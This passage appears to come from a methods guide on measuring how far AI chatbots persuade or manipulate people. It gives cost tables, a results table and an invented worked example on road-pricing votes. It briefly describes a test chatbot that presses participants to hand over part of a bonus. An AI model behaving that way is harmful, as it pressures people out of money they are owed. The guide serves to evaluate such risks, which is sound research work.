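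| Step | Participants | Cost, assuming £4 for a session with a conversation and £1 for a short survey |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the bias | 40 | £40 |
| Basic experiment with two groups | 1,780 | £7,100 |
| Demand treatment | 1,780 more | £7,100 |
| Disguised follow-up, including the £1 donations | 2,490 returning | £5,000 |
| Standard list experiment on its own, to detect a 10-point effect | 12,500 | £50,000 |

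When compliance is the harm, the evaluator needs to measure a different outcome and can usually omit the follow-up. For example, the chatbot might press participants to send it part of a bonus they have already received, while a control chatbot makes the same request once and accepts a refusal. Participants decide during the conversation, so the demand treatment has to come before it. Some participants read that the researchers expect most people to pay, and others read that the researchers expect most people to refuse. If the difference between the two chatbots stays about the same under both instructions, a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain it.

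### What each pattern of results permits

The table covers studies of private change. "Holds" means that the interval for the interaction excludes any change large enough to matter, and that the sentence informed the control group.

| Immediate effect when both groups know the wanted answer | Disguised follow-up | Unrequested action | Conclusion permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Clear effect | Clear effect | The chatbot changed private attitudes, and the change lasted and affected a choice |
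| Holds | Clear effect | No effect, precisely measured | Private attitudes changed, but not enough to alter this choice |
| Holds | No effect, precisely measured | No effect | Answers changed during the session. The private change was brief, or people were being polite to the chatbot |
| Shrinks | Clear effect | Either result | Some of the immediate effect was demand. The follow-up gives the figure to report |
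| Shrinks | No effect, precisely measured | No effect | The chatbot changed what people reported. The study does not support a claim of lasting private change |
| Grows | Clear effect | Either result | The original rating may have understated persuasion, and nobody should adjust it downwards |
| No immediate effect | Clear effect | Either result | People may have hidden a change at first. Repeat the study before relying on this |
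| No immediate effect | No effect | Clear effect | The chatbot got people to act on views they already held |
| Any result | Too imprecise to tell | Too imprecise to tell | The study supports a claim about reported attitudes only |

A follow-up counts as precise if its interval excludes the smallest effect that would matter for the feared harm. An estimate of 1 point with a margin of 5 does not show that the effect disappeared.

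### One evaluation from raw effect to final statement

Suppose a company wants to know whether a political campaign could use its model to win votes in a referendum on road pricing. All the results here are invented. The table can also be used as a reporting template, because each row contains information readers need to judge the conclusion.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The feared harm, and the attitude or act it depends on | Votes in a referendum in four weeks, which depend on private support at that time |
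| Conversation | The model's instructions, the length, and what participants knew | Ten minutes with a chatbot that openly argued for road pricing |
| Comparison | What the control group did | Ten minutes of chat about cooking |
| Predicted bias | Direction and largest likely size, written down beforehand | Effect too large by 0 to 5 points |
| Raw effect | Points, SDs and 95% interval | 11 points (9.5 to 12.5), or 0.44 SD |
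| Effect with the demand sentence | The new effect and the change | 8 points (6.5 to 9.5), a fall of 3 (0.9 to 5.1) |
| Guesses about the purpose | Share in each cell who thought the researchers wanted more support | Persuasive chat: 85% without the sentence, 90% with it. Control: 30% and 65% |
| Follow-up | Delay, return rates, effect, and immediate effect among the same people | Four weeks, 70% returned from both groups, 4 points (2.4 to 5.6), down from 9.5 |
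| Disguise | Share in each group who recognised the study | 12% after the persuasive chat, 8% in the control group |
| Action | Effect, who asked for it and who could see it | 3 percentage points more gave to the side favouring road pricing (−1 to 7). The chatbot did not ask, and only group totals were visible |
| Missing people | Dropouts, exclusions and withdrawals by group | 3% after the persuasive chat, 2% in the control group |

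The prediction comes from the simplified formula for misreporting. The control group averages 50, the pilot suggests that participants think the researchers want an answer near 100, and the issue is mild enough to justify a pressure weight of 0 to 0.1. Ratings could therefore rise by up to 0.1 × (100 − 50) = 5 points even if private attitudes don't change.

Without the demand sentence, the persuasive group averages 61 and the control group 50, a raw effect of 11 points. With it, they average 62 and 54. The sentence raised the control group's answers by 4 points and the persuasive group's by only 1, as expected if people in the persuasive group already knew which answer seemed wanted.

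The resulting fall of 3 points probably understates demand, because the sentence narrowed the gap between the groups' guesses about the purpose by only 30 percentage points, from 55 to 25. If ratings respond in proportion to this knowledge, closing the whole gap would have reduced the effect by 3 × 55/30 = 5.5 points, leaving 5.5. That estimate has a margin of error of about 3 points and assumes that both groups shift their ratings equally when they know what the researchers want, so it should accompany the measured fall and not replace it.

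The follow-up matters most for this claim. Among the participants who returned four weeks later, support was 4 points higher in the group that had talked to the persuasive chatbot. If the chatbot had no lasting effect on the 30% who did not return, its average effect across everyone would be 2.8 points.

The donation result neither supports nor contradicts the follow-up. A 4-point change is 0.16 SD. If opinions are normally distributed around the midpoint and everyone gives to the side they favour, a change of that size should switch about 6 in every 100 donations. The donation result's interval, −1 to 7, includes both 6 and zero.

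The company could then publish this statement:

One ten-minute conversation raised reported support for road pricing by 11 points out of 100. Probably 3 to 6 of those points arose because participants knew which answer the researchers seemed to want. Four weeks later, in a survey that few participants connected with the study, support was still 4 points higher (95% interval 2.4 to 5.6) among the 70% who returned. The donation result was too imprecise to show whether people would act on this change.

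A headline figure of 11 points would have been almost three times the 4-point effect that remained when the votes were due. Even that smaller effect applies only to people who have such a conversation. Kalla's covert experiment suggests that a chatbot that has to wait for the subject to come up would have a much smaller effect.

### When fewer checks will do

Many researchers would reply that demand effects are usually small. If the results from ordinary online surveys carry over to chatbots, demand effects are not a serious concern for a study that finds a large effect and claims only that the chatbot persuaded some people. They remain a concern when the measured effect is small or its exact size is used in another calculation.

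For example, Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. If only 7 of every 11 measured points were private change, the cost would rise to between $75 and $118, and the advantage could disappear. The estimate for traditional campaigns may need a correction too, so the advantage could also remain. The comparison depends on how much of the change is private, which researchers rarely measure.

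Cost is a good reason for a small academic team to skip most of the protocol. The team can still predict the bias, report the template items that apply, and limit its claim to reported attitudes. It should not run a demand treatment with 100 people per cell, because the margin of error on the interaction would exceed 6 points and a null result would be falsely reassuring.

Large developers have less excuse for omitting these checks. The main protocol costs about £19,000 on the assumptions above and needs 3,560 participants, about a third of the number in Google DeepMind's larger study. That study consisted of nine experiments with about 1,100 people each, so adding every check to all nine would be expensive. A developer could instead add them to the experiment with the strongest immediate effect, and repeat them when the procedure or the model's style changes substantially.

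The best argument for not correcting for misreporting is that it cancels out when researchers compare two models, if both models cause the same amount of it. That assumption is reasonable when the models follow the same instructions, write replies of similar length and tone, and argue about the same issues with the same kind of participants. Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro probably benefits from this cancellation.

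A constant bias is still a problem for an evaluator who has to decide whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 10 points of private change and the measured effect is 11, the actual private change could be above 10 or well below it, even if the study ranks the models accurately.

The assumption also fails when a developer has selected one of the models for its high ratings, because this may have favored an ingratiating style. Comparisons between countries are doubtful for a similar reason. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, participants in India were more likely than those in Britain and the United States to commit to an action on health and public policy, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. They may have been more willing to act on the beliefs they had, or the countries may have different customs about agreeing to a request.

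Testing whether demand effects differ between two models requires no control group, so it takes fewer participants than it might seem. The evaluator randomly assigns people to model A or model B, shows half of each group the demand sentence, and checks whether the gap between the models changes. On the same assumptions as before, detecting a 3-point change again takes about 890 people per cell. This check covers only the wish to please the researcher. If one model is much more likeable than the other, participants may still be more polite to it, so the evaluator would also need to compare the two models in a disguised follow-up.
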